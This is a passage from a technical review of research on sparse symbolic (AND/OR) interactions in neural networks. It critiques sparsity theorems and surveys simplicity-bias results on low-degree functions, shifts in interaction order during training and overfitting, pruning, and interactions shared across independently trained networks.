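The proofs also cover OR interactions. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) argued that the earlier proof extends to OR effects if "kept" and "masked" are swapped. That is correct, but the assumptions must be swapped too. The proof for AND effects assumes that the output does not drop too much under heavy masking, so the proof for OR effects must assume that it drops by enough when only a few words are masked. A review with many interchangeable negative words would violate the OR assumption, because masking any one of them does not change the output. The 2026 version avoids this problem by handling both kinds of effect together.

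It does this by finding, among all possible order sums for AND and OR effects, those that reproduce every average to within ε and have the smallest total absolute size. M is that total. (Ren and colleagues used M for the maximum order.) AND sums suit curves that rise slowly at first, while OR sums suit curves that rise quickly and then level off. A straight line from 0 to 1 needs little beyond single-word effects, and its M is just under 1.

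The bound on the number of salient interactions is then

U = M/(ηε),

where ε is also the salience threshold. The ratio η now covers all orders at once. It is the sum of the absolute order sums divided by the total absolute size of all individual effects.

Zhang and colleagues measured η instead of deriving it. It averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks, and it exceeded 0.1 for over 96.6% of the language inputs and over 86.9% of the images. If M is 2 and ε is 0.02, U is about 266 at the language models' average η and 405 at the image networks'. At η = 0.1 it is 1,000, which is almost no restriction for an input with ten variables, because 1,024 AND effects can reproduce any function exactly. As many as 13% of the images had an η of about 0.1 or less.

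To find out how large M typically is, the researchers drew 10,000 random sequences of averages that meet the two criteria for each combination of n, c and ε, and calculated M for every sequence. They report 95th percentiles of up to 7.8 and up to 108.5, depending on the setting, and compare them with the 2^(n+1) candidate interactions, although M is not a count. With η = 0.376 and ε = 0.02, the two values give bounds of about 1,040 and 14,400 on the number of effects. Since 2^n effects are enough to represent any function, the smaller bound is informative only with 11 or more variables and the larger only with 14 or more.

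All effects are active on the full input, so M is at least v(N) − ε. If v(N) is close to 1, U is therefore at least 130 at the language models' average η, well above the measured average counts, which ranged from 10 to 79.

### Gaps in the 2026 argument

A 95th percentile leaves out one sampled sequence in 20, and real networks don't draw their averages at random. The sampling therefore shows that M is usually moderate for random curves that meet the criteria, but doesn't prove that it must be. Calculating M from each network's own averages would be more direct.

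The two criteria don't guarantee a small M. For example, suppose the average output for ten words rises in steps that alternate between 0.199 and 0.001, starting with 0.199. This pattern meets both criteria with c = 2. Low-order effects can't reproduce a slope that alternates at every step, so the tenth-order sums alone must total about 30 to match the averages within 0.02. U is then at least 1,500, even with no cancellation. Zhang and colleagues argue that averaging over many masks makes abrupt changes unlikely, and a real network probably wouldn't produce this pattern. But the proof would need a condition that rules it out, such as limits on the higher differences as well as the second.

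The formula also requires M and η to describe the same set of interactions. If M comes from the optimisation and η from a network's extracted effects, U can be too low. For example, a function might have an AND effect of +1 for one pair of words, an OR effect of −1 for another pair, and three other words that add 1 each. Its absolute effects total 5, and η is 1 because the AND and OR sums are counted separately and nothing cancels within either. But a function with two AND pairs and one single word, each with an effect of +1, has the same averages and a total of 3. M is therefore at most 3, so M/η is below the first function's total strength of 5. Zhang and colleagues describe M as a practical estimator of sparsity, which is safer than calling it a strict bound.

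### How much depends on cancellation

Cancellation is the main way a dense network could fall outside both theorems. In a function of 300 words, for example, half of the 44,850 pairs could have an effect of +1 and the other half −1. The pair effects would sum to zero, so the average outputs would be exactly the same as if there were no pair effects. Adding a strong effect for each single word makes the curve a straight line. The function then meets every condition on the averages despite having tens of thousands of interactions, and only η distinguishes it from a sparse function.

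Ren and colleagues reply that even in this case, the number of salient interactions is far below the number of possible groups unless η(k) is exponentially small. This is true for high orders in long inputs, where the number of possible groups is very large. But ten words form only 45 pairs, and even mild cancellation raises the bound above 45.

Later work from the same group found strong cancellation among some of the interactions that language models encode. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* measured a related ratio, the size of the net effect divided by the total absolute effect. It was close to zero for interactions that disappeared during fine-tuning, with roughly half pushing towards the model's answer and half away from it. The ratio was higher for interactions that survived. This ratio also counts cancellation between interactions of different orders,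 so it can be near zero when η isn't. Even so, the paper treats cancelling interactions as a common form of noise in language models before fine-tuning, whereas the 2024 theorem treats near-complete cancellation as an extreme case. The paper restates the theorem's three assumptions as common conditions and checks sparsity directly on 20 inputs per model, but doesn't test the assumptions.

The reliance on η also limits what the theorems can predict, because η(k) is a ratio of individual effects and calculating it exactly requires all of them. A researcher who has all the effects can count the salient ones directly. Ren and colleagues say that their theory guarantees sparsity without anyone having to compute the interactions, and they are right that monotonicity and p take little computation to check. Running a network on t random masks for each number of visible variables takes about n × t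 runs instead of 2^n, so researchers could test both conditions on reviews of several hundred words.

### Networks and other functions

Neither proof refers to layers, weights or training, and a function doesn't have to be a neural network to meet the 2024 assumptions. The squared fraction of visible words meets all three, with a maximum order of two, p = 2 and no cancellation. A decision tree or a lookup table could also meet them.

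Both papers present this generality as a strength. Ren and colleagues rely on it to claim that sparsity comes from the task, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that similar patterns may emerge in other black-box systems. The proofs do show that no particular architecture is necessary. But the claim about tasks assumes that a well-trained network must become more confident as less of the input is masked, and must cope with missing parts. That assumption is reasonable, and the measured curves support it for most inputs, but it is a separate empirical claim. Neither paper tests it by measuring the same curves in untrained networks. The theorems would apply equally well to those networks if the networks' averages were smooth and rising.

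## Why training favours low-degree functions

The Shanghai group's proofs apply to both lookup tables and trained networks, so they can't explain why training would lead to low-order functions. Researchers at several universities and Microsoft have studied that question with artificial tasks. The inputs are random bit strings, and the researchers choose the function to be learned, so they know its Fourier coefficients exactly.

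Research points to three sources of bias towards low-degree functions. Networks with random parameters often compute simple functions before any training. Gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its parameters in small steps to reduce its error, usually finds low-degree terms first. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can represent highly sensitive functions only with finely tuned parameters.

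### Average sensitivity and degree

A function's sensitivity at one input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs. When outputs can take values other than ±1, each flip counts as the square of half the change it causes. Haris and colleagues use a standard identity that links this quantity to the Fourier expansion:

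average sensitivity = Σ |T| F(T)²,

where the sum runs over all sets T. Each squared coefficient counts in proportion to its degree.

In the "never fails" example, adding or removing "never" changes the output by 1 when "fails" is masked and by 2 when it is visible. Halving and squaring these changes gives 0.25 and 1, which average 0.625. The same calculation for "fails" also gives 0.625, so the average sensitivity, which is the sum over both words, is 1.25. Multiplying each squared coefficient by its degree and adding the results gives the same total, 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 2 × 0.5625 = 1.25. Dividing 1.25 by the total squared weight of the non-constant terms, 0.6875, gives an average degree of about 1.8.

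A low average degree limits the weight on high-degree terms. If the average is 1.5, for instance, terms of degree six or above carry at most 10% of the non-constant weight.

### Majority and parity

Low degree doesn't imply sparsity. The standard counterexample is majority, which returns +1 if most of the bits are +1, and −1 otherwise. On three bits it equals ½(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3), so the single-bit terms account for 75% of the weight. As the number of bits n grows, their share falls to about 64%, divided equally among n terms. Sparsity doesn't imply low degree either, since parity has all its weight on one term of degree n.

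| Function of 101 bits | Average sensitivity | Degree of the largest terms | Terms needed for an R² of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| parity | 101 | 101 | 1 |
| first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| majority | 8 | 1 | 79 |
| average of all bits | 0.01 | 1 | 51 |

Going beyond 64% for majority is expensive. The next-largest terms are the 166,650 triples, which together add only about 11 percentage points.

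Friedgut's theorem connects low sensitivity to a kind of sparsity. If a function with yes-or-no outputs has low average sensitivity, some function of a limited number of bits agrees with it on nearly all inputs. But that limit grows exponentially with the sensitivity, and the theorem doesn't cover real-valued outputs such as log odds. For example, the average of all the bits has almost no sensitivity, yet it depends on every bit equally. A bias towards low sensitivity could therefore explain why networks' interactions are low-order without explaining why there are few of them.

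### Random parameters

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, examined random, untrained networks with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and a yes-or-no output. Some functions appeared many times, although there are 2^128 possible functions of this kind and, if all were equally likely, even ten billion networks would almost certainly produce no repeats. The common functions all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, which means that their lists of 128 outputs compress well. Frequency also correlated with two measures related to sensitivity.

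To connect this to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that training picks almost uniformly among the parameter settings that fit the training data. If so, training is more likely to produce functions that occupy more of the parameter space. They state this assumption informally, and the experiments on training order below suggest that it leaves out a lot.

The bias also depends on the network's design. The 2018 experiment used ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, repeated it with 10,000 random networks and found that one function made up more than 10% of the sample. When they switched to units with an S-shaped response and gave them large weights, no function appeared twice.

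Yang and Salman explain the difference with a theory of very wide networks. A random network of this kind is a sum of parities whose coefficients are independent random numbers, and the variance of each coefficient depends only on its degree. In the ReLU networks, the constant term had over 80% of the variance, so the typical "simple function" was nearly constant. In deep networks with S-shaped units and large weights, coefficients of every odd degree had the same variance, so a typical function resembled noise. Yang and Salman could prove only a weak bias for all fully connected networks. A coefficient's variance never rises from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next. Higher degrees can still have more total variance because they have more terms.

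The exhaustive studies lack an untrained control, but this theory indicates what to expect from one. In a random wide network, every pair of inputs has the same variance, so no small set of pairs is favoured. The network's function may be low-degree, but it isn't sparse within each degree. With ten variables, an untrained network could still look sparse, because only 56 terms have degree two or less. With 300 variables there are 45,151 such terms, so the hundred or so that SPEX needs for a long review are much harder to attribute to random parameters.

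Transformers with random weights show the bias too. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared them with LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. With weights drawn from a wide range, the transformers were far more likely than the LSTMs to have very low sensitivity on 20-bit strings. With the starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, but the transformers' was lower.

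### Learning low-degree terms first

Yang and Salman's theory also describes training. In a very wide network, gradient descent reduces the error in each Fourier coefficient separately. After t steps, the fraction of the original error that remains is

(1 − 2αμ)^t,

where α is the step size and μ is a number that depends only on the coefficient's degree. If 2αμ is 0.5, the error halves in one step. If it is 0.005, halving takes 138 steps. For an input of d bits, μ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d^k at degree k, so each extra degree multiplies the training time by something like d. (Depth weakens the effect somewhat: in their experiments on 128-bit inputs, the best number of layers rose with the degree of the target.)

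Ordinary networks can do better than this theory allows, because training also changes the features they compute. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained the same five-layer network on two functions of 30 bits, the single term x1x2…x10 and the "staircase" x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 + … + x1x2…x10. The network made no progress on the single term but learned the whole staircase almost perfectly, picking up its coefficients in order of degree. Once a network has learned x1, it can find x1x2 more easily, and each further term adds only one new variable.

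*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) gives a sharper result for functions that depend on only a few of their d input bits. A wide two-layer network can learn such a function from a number of examples proportional to d only if the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. This condition is also sufficient, apart from rare exceptions. For example, x1 + x1x2 + x2x3 + x3x4 meets the condition, but x1 + x1x2 + x3x4 does not, because its last term adds two new variables.

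Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended this to larger jumps. A function's leap is the largest number of new variables that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjecture that training takes about d^(leap−1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1. With 100 input bits, learning x1x2x3x4 alone would take roughly a million steps, while x1x2 + x1x2x3x4 would take roughly a hundred, ignoring constants and logarithms. In one simulation, a network learned a function with terms of degree 1, 5, 9 and 14 in that order, with a long plateau before each new term. The proof covers only some functions of normally distributed inputs and a two-layer network with a modified training procedure.

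These results suggest that the main obstacle is the size of the jump rather than the degree itself, since training can reach a term of degree 14 if suitable smaller terms lead up to it. They may also explain the hierarchy that Butler and colleagues found, where nearly every large interaction could be built one word at a time from other large ones. The original staircase property requires that structure, but the 2022 condition is looser. For example, the function x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1x2x3x4 meets the 2022 condition without containing any pairs or triples.

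None of this work derives sparsity from training. The 2022 and 2023 papers assume that the target depends on a small, fixed number of bits, and the 2021 proof assumes a limited number of terms. This is reasonable for many tasks and agrees with the view of Ren and colleagues that sparsity comes from the task, but it means that the number of terms in the trained network reflects the data rather than the training process.

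Bhattamishra and colleagues tested which functions networks learn when many functions fit the training data. They trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. About a trillion such strings exist, so the training data barely constrain the function as a whole, and the learned function's sensitivity mostly reflects the network's own bias. Sensitivity rose during training in both transformers and LSTMs, but the transformers were much less sensitive than the LSTMs when they reached zero training error. Sensitivity also rose during training on two sets of film reviews.

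In another experiment, the correct label depended on only a few of the bits, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. The transformers still learned the correct functions almost perfectly, while the LSTMs memorised the errors. This is the best evidence here that training can favour sparse functions as well as low-degree ones. But the experiment compares a sparse function with memorised noise, not with a dense low-degree function such as majority over all the bits.

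### Why parity is fragile in a transformer

A transformer combines information from different positions by averaging, so flipping one bit among n usually changes the result by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to make that tiny change reverse the output. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a list of internal values by their standard deviation, which greatly magnifies small differences when the standard deviation is close to zero.

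Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that this solution is fragile. Suppose a transformer has outputs of ±1 and all its parameters shift slightly in a random direction. For long enough inputs, the mean squared change in its output is at least its average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that is tiny in wide networks. For parity this bound is close to 1, which is the error the transformer would have if it output zero on every input. For majority, whose average sensitivity grows only like √n, the bound shrinks towards zero. Parameter settings that compute parity on long inputs are therefore isolated, because the settings around them compute something else.

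Their experiments fit the theory. When they trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the effect of small parameter changes grew steadily with input length for parity. For majority, the first bit and the average, the effect was orders of magnitude smaller and barely grew. They also replicated the Oxford group's finding on generalisation. After training on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to a random ten-bit function, transformers filled in the rest with a less sensitive function than the true one.

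Hahn and Rofin list several limits to the theory. It concerns very long inputs and covers transformers that read the whole input at once, whereas most language models process each word without access to later ones. It also describes which solutions are stable but doesn't predict which ones training will find, and other experiments show that networks can learn parity under suitable conditions.

Writing out intermediate steps also removes the difficulty. The parity of the first ten bits depends only on the parity of the first nine and on the tenth bit, so each step has low sensitivity however long the input is. With intermediate steps, small parameter changes still had little effect for inputs of around 300 bits. When a model reasons at length before answering, the bias therefore applies to each token it writes, but the final answer can still be a highly sensitive function of the prompt.

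### Inputs with zero sensitivity

Average sensitivity can hide large differences between inputs. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied how many inputs have each level of sensitivity. Hahn is a co-author, and the proof builds on his work with Rofin. It shows that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has inputs where no single flip changes the answer, once the inputs are long enough. The number of such inputs is at least

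N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5),

where N is the input length, D the network's width and L its number of layers. A random Boolean function has one such input on average, and about 37% of random functions have none.

Parity has no inputs of zero sensitivity, so random transformers almost never compute it on long inputs. The same is true of the function that returns the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the answer, even though this function has only one term, of degree 1. Majority has a huge number of zero-sensitivity inputs, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that transformers in a sizeable region of parameter space compute it. On very long inputs, the theory therefore favours majority, which is dense, over the sparse first-bit function.

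In practice, transformers learn the first-bit function easily at moderate lengths. For LLaMA-7B, with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the formula gives roughly N^59. This exceeds the total number of N-bit strings until N reaches about 535, so the guarantee can't hold for shorter inputs. The guarantee also assumes that layer normalisation has no small constant in its denominator to prevent division by zero. With such a constant, the paper proves that a transformer can't compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin of confidence at every length, which rules out majority too. These results concern extreme lengths, and the experiments are more relevant to prompts of ten or even 300 words. In the experiments, the sensitivities of random transformers clustered near zero, and the bias persisted after training.

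### Noise stability in language models

Haris and colleagues argue that average sensitivity is a poor measure for language models, partly because word embeddings are lists of real numbers, which nobody can flip like bits. They propose noise stability, which changes the whole input at once. It is the average of f(X)f(Y), where X is a random input and Y is a noisy copy whose correlation with X is ρ. In Fourier terms,

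noise stability = Σ ρ^|T| F(T)².

At ρ = 0.9, a single-variable term keeps 90% of its weight, while a term of degree 20 keeps 12%. Therefore, if noise removes a share δ of the total weight, terms of degree k or more can hold at most δ/(1 − ρ^k) of the total. (The printed lemma in the paper is missing a minus sign.) The same formula holds for real-valued inputs, with different basis functions in place of parities.

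The researchers used average sensitivity and noise stability to calculate upper bounds on the weight at degree 15 or above for inputs of 256 tokens. For GPT-2, the bounds were 0.003 from average sensitivity and 0.0005 from noise stability. For RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, they were 0.19 and 0.02. Noise stability also gave the smaller bound for BERT and Gemma.

The bounds are low, but they are shares of a total that includes the constant term. If GPT-2's figure of 0.003 is its average sensitivity divided by 15, then everything that varies with the input is at most 4.5% of that total. High-degree terms could hold a larger share of that varying part, which is what matters for explaining outputs. The theory also assumes normally distributed inputs, and adding noise to embeddings differs from masking words.

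The paper also reports that all 256 tokens had some influence, but only 5 to 10 had at least a tenth of the total each, compared with the 1,024 that Friedgut's theorem would allow. No network could have more than ten such tokens, because the shares add up to 1. The lower figure of five is more informative, because five such tokens hold at least half of the influence. But the first and last tokens were consistently the most influential, so some of the concentration comes from position rather than meaning.

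Haris and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards noise stability. The term cut the training needed for a modular addition task from about 4,500 iterations to 3,300. On a language-modelling dataset, the model reached high accuracy in about 75% fewer iterations. Without the term, language models became less stable to noise as training continued, which is consistent with networks learning simple functions first and adding sensitive ones later.

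### When the simpler function is wrong

A bias towards simple functions helps only if the true function is simple. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on inputs in which each bit had been flipped with probability p, but the labels came from the original bits. They then tested the networks on clean inputs.

Randomly flipping input bits favours simpler functions. Suppose the label is "yes" only when three particular bits are all 1, and each bit is flipped with probability p = 0.25. Even when all three noisy bits are 1, the chance that all three were originally 1 is 0.75³, or 42%. The best prediction on the noisy data is therefore always "no", although this is wrong for one clean input in eight. In general, the noise multiplies each Fourier coefficient of degree k by (1 − 2p)^k, so it shrinks high-degree coefficients most.

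The researchers generated 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant bits. In every case, the best predictor for noisy data was no more sensitive than the true function, and usually much less sensitive. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data, but they recovered the true function only when it nearly matched the best predictor. Parity and majority over an odd number of bits are exceptions, because noise shrinks their coefficients without changing the best prediction. Transformers learned sparse versions of both from noisy data more reliably than LSTMs did. Experiments limited to these two functions would therefore have overstated how well transformers recover true functions from noisy data.

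Most of these failures can be explained without a simplicity bias, since any method that minimises error on noisy data should choose the simpler function. To isolate the bias, Peters and colleagues paired a true function with a much less sensitive alternative that had nearly the same error on noisy data. Transformers learned the alternative. When the researchers changed the training objective to penalise low sensitivity, transformers could learn the true function, but only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. This is good causal evidence for the bias, although it comes from one specially designed function and fairly high noise. Low-order interactions in a trained network therefore don't show that the task itself is low-order, since the network may have learned a simplified version of it.

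### From random bits to masked sentences

The theorems and the interaction measurements describe different functions. In the theorems, a network learns from random, usually independent bits, and degree refers to its output over all possible inputs. The measurements start from one real sentence, and v describes how the model's output changes as researchers hide parts of it. Most language models were never trained on sentences masked this way, so the order in which gradient descent learns a function's terms doesn't directly constrain v.

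Dependence between words widens the gap. If two words always appear together in the training data, a joint effect and separate effects fit the data equally well. The data therefore don't determine how the network should respond to one word without the other, which is the kind of input that masking produces.

Averages over all inputs can also miss what happens near one of them. For example, a network's output might follow a single word, except when twenty particular words are all present, in which case it returns the parity of ten others. On random bits, its average sensitivity is almost exactly 1. But if a researcher takes an input that contains the twenty words, leaves them visible and masks the other ten, v is a parity of degree ten. A strict limit on the network's degree would rule this out, because fixing some variables can't raise a function's degree, but the results on training show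 only a tendency towards low degree.

The theory therefore makes low-order interactions in real sentences more plausible but does not predict them. Researchers could test the connection by measuring the average sensitivity of v. They would pick random masks for a 300-word review, switch one random word between kept and masked each time, and record the square of half the change in the output. The average of these squares, multiplied by the number of words and divided by the variance of v, is the average degree. This method requires only pairs of model runs, with no surrogate or assumption of sparsity. For the long reviews where SPEX leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained, it would help show whether the missing part is many small low-degree terms or high-degree ones.

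## How interaction order changes during training and overfitting

Zhang's group tracked interactions in image, text and 3D-shape networks by saving copies of each network during training and extracting the interactions from each copy. The group reports that interaction order first falls and then rises, and that the rise begins when the network starts to overfit, meaning that the gap between its performance on training examples and on new ones grows.

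### Two phases of training

For *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, the group trained these networks:

| Data | Networks | Share of training labels replaced at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | VGG-11 | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | VGG-11, VGG-16 | 1% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | AlexNet, VGG-16 | 5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (50 of its 200 classes) | VGG-16 | none |
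| SST-2 (film reviews) | BERT-Tiny, BERT-Medium | none |
| ShapeNet (3D shapes) | DGCNN | none |

Training lasted 256 epochs (passes through the data), or 512 for DGCNN. At several points, the researchers measured all the interactions among ten variables in each of 50 test inputs.

Before training, most of the interaction strength was in the middle orders. In the first phase, the middle and high orders shrank towards zero and the low orders grew. In the second phase, the networks gained interactions of steadily higher order. This phase began at about when the gap between test loss (the error on new examples) and training loss (the error on familiar examples) started to widen. The researchers added the wrong labels to make overfitting more visible, but the pattern also appeared on the three datasets without them.

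In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues found the same two phases in a VGG-16 network trained for 256 epochs on all 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. First- and second-order interactions dominated after 8 epochs, and middle- and high-order interactions grew again later.

These curves partly provide the untrained control that the exhaustive studies lack. The interactions move from middle to low orders during training even though the masking method, number of variables and search stay the same, so the method doesn't make every network look low-order.

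The change in the first phase may be smaller than it looks, however, because both studies plot the strength of each order relative to the average across orders. For example, if the middle orders start with a total strength of 8 and the low orders with 2, and training raises only the low orders, to 32, the middle orders' share falls from 80% to 20%. Both studies also tie the salience threshold to the average change in output between the full and the fully masked input. The threshold therefore rises as the outputs grow, and unchanged effects can drop out of the plot completely. This objection applies less to the second phase, because the higher orders gain share even though the outputs keep growing.

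### Why untrained networks look middle-order

Ten variables form only 10 groups of one but 252 groups of five. If every group had a random effect of the same typical size, the total strength would peak at order five. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, use this count to model interactions that don't generalise. To test the idea, they added random noise to the parameters of trained image classifiers. The interactions changed mainly in the middle orders, and the changes grew as the noise increased. Small adversarial changes to the input images had a similar effect.

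The networks learned nothing in either experiment, so middle-order strength can appear because a network's outputs have become more irregular, without the network learning any complex pattern. The plain AND formula would exaggerate this effect because it magnifies irregularities more at each higher order. If the errors in the outputs were independent, the total strength for ten variables would peak at order six.

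The same magnification helps reconcile these measurements with the finding that random networks often compute low-degree functions. Suppose each of ten single-variable Fourier coefficients has size 1, and each of the 210 degree-six coefficients has size 0.02 and a random sign. The degree-six terms account for less than 1% of the variance. In the AND basis, though, each group of six variables has an effect of size 1.28, and the sizes of these effects add up to 269, compared with about 20 for the single variables. Searching for a sparse AND–OR description would remove some of this strength, but the share of interaction strength at each order can still differ greatly from the share of variance.

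### The theory of falling noise

The 2024 paper also offers a theory of the two phases. It treats a partly trained network as the best available fit to the outputs of the finished network while noise disturbs every interaction. The fit minimises

mean squared error + σ² Σ 2^|S| w(S)²,

where w(S) is the effect assigned to the set S and σ² is the noise level. Each extra variable doubles the penalty on an effect of a given size.

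A single AND effect of order k, fitted on its own, shows how this works. The effect is active in only one of 2^k maskings, so omitting it reduces accuracy only slightly, while including it adds a large penalty. The best fit keeps 1/(1 + 4^k σ²) of the effect's final size. At σ² = 0.01, this is 96% for a first-order effect, 61% for a third-order one and 2% for a sixth-order one. If σ² falls to 0.0001, the sixth-order effect reaches 71% of its final size. As the noise falls, the best fit therefore includes progressively higher orders, as in the second phase. The paper explains the first phase as the random initial interactions converging to the best fit while the noise is still high.

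The theory matches the measured distributions closely, but the researchers took the target interactions from the finished network and chose σ² at each epoch to give the best match. The theory therefore describes the path from a simple network to the finished one, but it can't predict whether or when higher orders will appear. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* acknowledges that the relationship between σ² and actual training is unclear. It also uses numerical curves instead of a proof to support a key step, the claim that lower noise always shifts the balance towards higher orders.

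The penalty arises only from the paper's questionable assumption that the noise in each term grows in proportion to its effect. The paper proves that random errors in the outputs add noise to each interaction, but the size of this noise does not depend on the interaction's strength. Such noise would raise the error by the same amount for every choice of effects, so it would not penalize large ones. The gradient descent results in the previous section do not need this assumption to explain why networks learn low-degree interactions first, but they cover only artificial tasks.

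### Which orders a second network shares

To test whether interactions generalise, Zhang and colleagues divided the Tiny-ImageNet training images into two halves and trained a VGG-16 network on each. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if it was also salient in the second, with the same sign. Generalisable interactions accounted for over 70% of the first-order effect, compared with 32.75% at the sixth order. Across all orders, they accounted for 42.7% of the positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect.

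By this measure, more than half of the interaction strength in the fully trained network failed to generalise. But two networks can also differ because they started from different random parameters or saw the images in a different order. Training a third network on the first half again, from a new starting point, would separate these causes. If it also shared only about a third of the sixth-order effect, the low figure would be weak evidence of overfitting.

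The test is also harder for high-order interactions to pass. Suppose irregularities in the outputs are about 1% of the average gap between the full and the fully masked output. Under the plain AND formula, the typical error in a sixth-order effect is then 8% of that gap, or four times the salience threshold. An interaction that both networks really have could easily fall below the threshold or change sign in one of them. The search removes some of this noise, but the study doesn't measure how much remains. (Low orders also have a higher chance rate of agreement, because there are only ten single patches but 210 groups of six.)

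### Fine-tuned language models

In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, the group looked for similar phases in pretrained language models. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on emotion labels for Reddit comments, legal questions or general instructions. Within about the first 1,000 training steps, the models lost many interactions. These nearly cancelled out, as described earlier, and were mostly high-order. Almost none of them also appeared in a second model fine-tuned on the same data. The surviving interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases the second model shared more than half of their strength. Later, as the gap between training and test loss grew, the models gained many new high-order interactions that largely cancelled out.

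The paper concludes that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, that this stage is extremely brief, and that a small number of examples is enough. But each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps covered about 64,000, and the whole emotion dataset has only about 58,000 comments. The useful stage therefore lasted roughly one full pass through that dataset, and the damage came as training repeated the same comments, up to 30 times in all. This is good evidence against excessive repetition, but it doesn't show that a small dataset would have been enough.

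The paper's categories also favour its conclusion. An interaction counts as preserved only if it stays above the threshold at every checkpoint, and one that drops below and then returns counts as new. Strong, stable effects are more likely to stay above the threshold, so the preserved group should look more reliable even if training changes nothing except the noise. The second model is a weak test of generalisation because it was trained on the same data and could have learned the same quirks.

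In another test, the researchers predicted the next token from one group of interactions at a time. The preserved interactions gave a lower test loss than the removed ones or those that emerged late. The cancellation almost guarantees this result, because effects that cancel add up to log odds near 0, or a probability of about 0.5 for the correct token, however the model arrived at its answer.

### Pruned networks

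Li and colleagues deleted parts of trained networks. In the two classifiers described earlier, light pruning mainly reduced the strength of high-order interactions, and the positive and negative effects it removed almost completely cancelled each other out.

Li and colleagues then extended the test to ten larger models, including four language models. In each experiment they skipped one block of layers or deleted 3% to 15% of the model's hidden dimensions, which are the numbers it passes from layer to layer. They called a deletion sensitive if it raised the test loss by more than a set amount:

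| Effect of the deletion | Low-order strength kept (orders 1–3) | High-order strength kept | Generalisable strength lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little damage | about 70% | about 15% | about 10% |
| Serious damage | about 40% | about 10% | about 35% |

High-order strength mostly disappeared in both cases, so it can't explain the difference in damage. Low-order strength tracks the damage much better. Retraining models of this size on test data was impractical, so an interaction counts as "generalisable" here if a separately trained model, usually of a different architecture, shares it.

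Li and colleagues overstate their case when they call the loss of low-order interactions the direct cause of the damage. All the effects must add up to the network's output on the full input. If the high-order effects cancel, the low-order ones make up nearly all of that output, so any deletion that ruins the output must also change them. Pointing to this loss restates the damage without explaining why deleting one block is worse than deleting another. The high-order effects could also be fragile partly because the AND formula magnifies noise.

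### Whether higher orders cause overfitting

Results from two other research groups, described in the previous section, agree with the second phase. Bhattamishra and colleagues saw sensitivity rise during training, and Haris and colleagues saw a loss of noise stability. Neither group used the AND formula, so magnified noise in AND effects can't explain their results. These results don't support the first phase, though. Transformers already have low sensitivity before training, so the early fall in order may appear only when researchers measure AND and OR strength.

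Higher-order interactions can also appear late in training for reasons unrelated to overfitting. In the simulation by Abbe and colleagues, the high-degree terms that the network learned last were part of the true function. Overfitting also tends to come late, so it can increase alongside higher-order interactions even if neither causes the other. Hard examples could produce the same association, because a network may need complex combinations of patches both to recognise an unusual bird correctly and to memorise a bird with the wrong label.

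To separate these explanations, one could train the same network for the same number of steps on far more data, which would keep the gap between training and test loss small. If high-order interactions still increased, overfitting couldn't be the main reason.

A preliminary experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to an intervention. They trained pairs of networks together on Tiny-ImageNet and penalised interactions that the two didn't share. The resulting VGG-16 and AlexNet networks kept their accuracy under heavier pruning than networks trained normally. This suggests that unshared interactions do some harm, or at least are unnecessary. But the penalty applied to unshared interactions of every order, and the experiment measured resistance to pruning, not overfitting. A direct test would penalise only high-order interactions and check whether the gap between training and test loss shrinks.

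## Whether independently trained networks share interactions

An interaction extracted from a single network may be an accident of that network's training or of the search that found it. Both are less likely if a separately trained network has the same interaction on the same input. Quanshi Zhang's group and its collaborators have made this comparison for small classifiers, image networks and language models.

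### The test

To test whether two networks share interactions, researchers give them the same input and extract AND and OR interactions from each. In the strictest version of the test, an interaction is shared if it has the same type, set of variables and sign in both networks and exceeds the salience threshold in both. Li and Zhang did not require the signs to match, and neither did Chen and colleagues.

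Li and Zhang compared networks with different random starting parameters or different architectures. Between 50% and 95% of the salient interactions in one network were also salient in the other. The share rose as they raised the first network's salience threshold from 5% to 30% of its largest effect, so stronger interactions were more likely to recur. Random sets of interactions of the same sizes usually overlapped by less than 5%.

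Interactions depend only on a network's responses to masking, so reporting the correlation between the two networks' outputs alongside the overlap in their interactions would help show how much the interactions add beyond that correlation.

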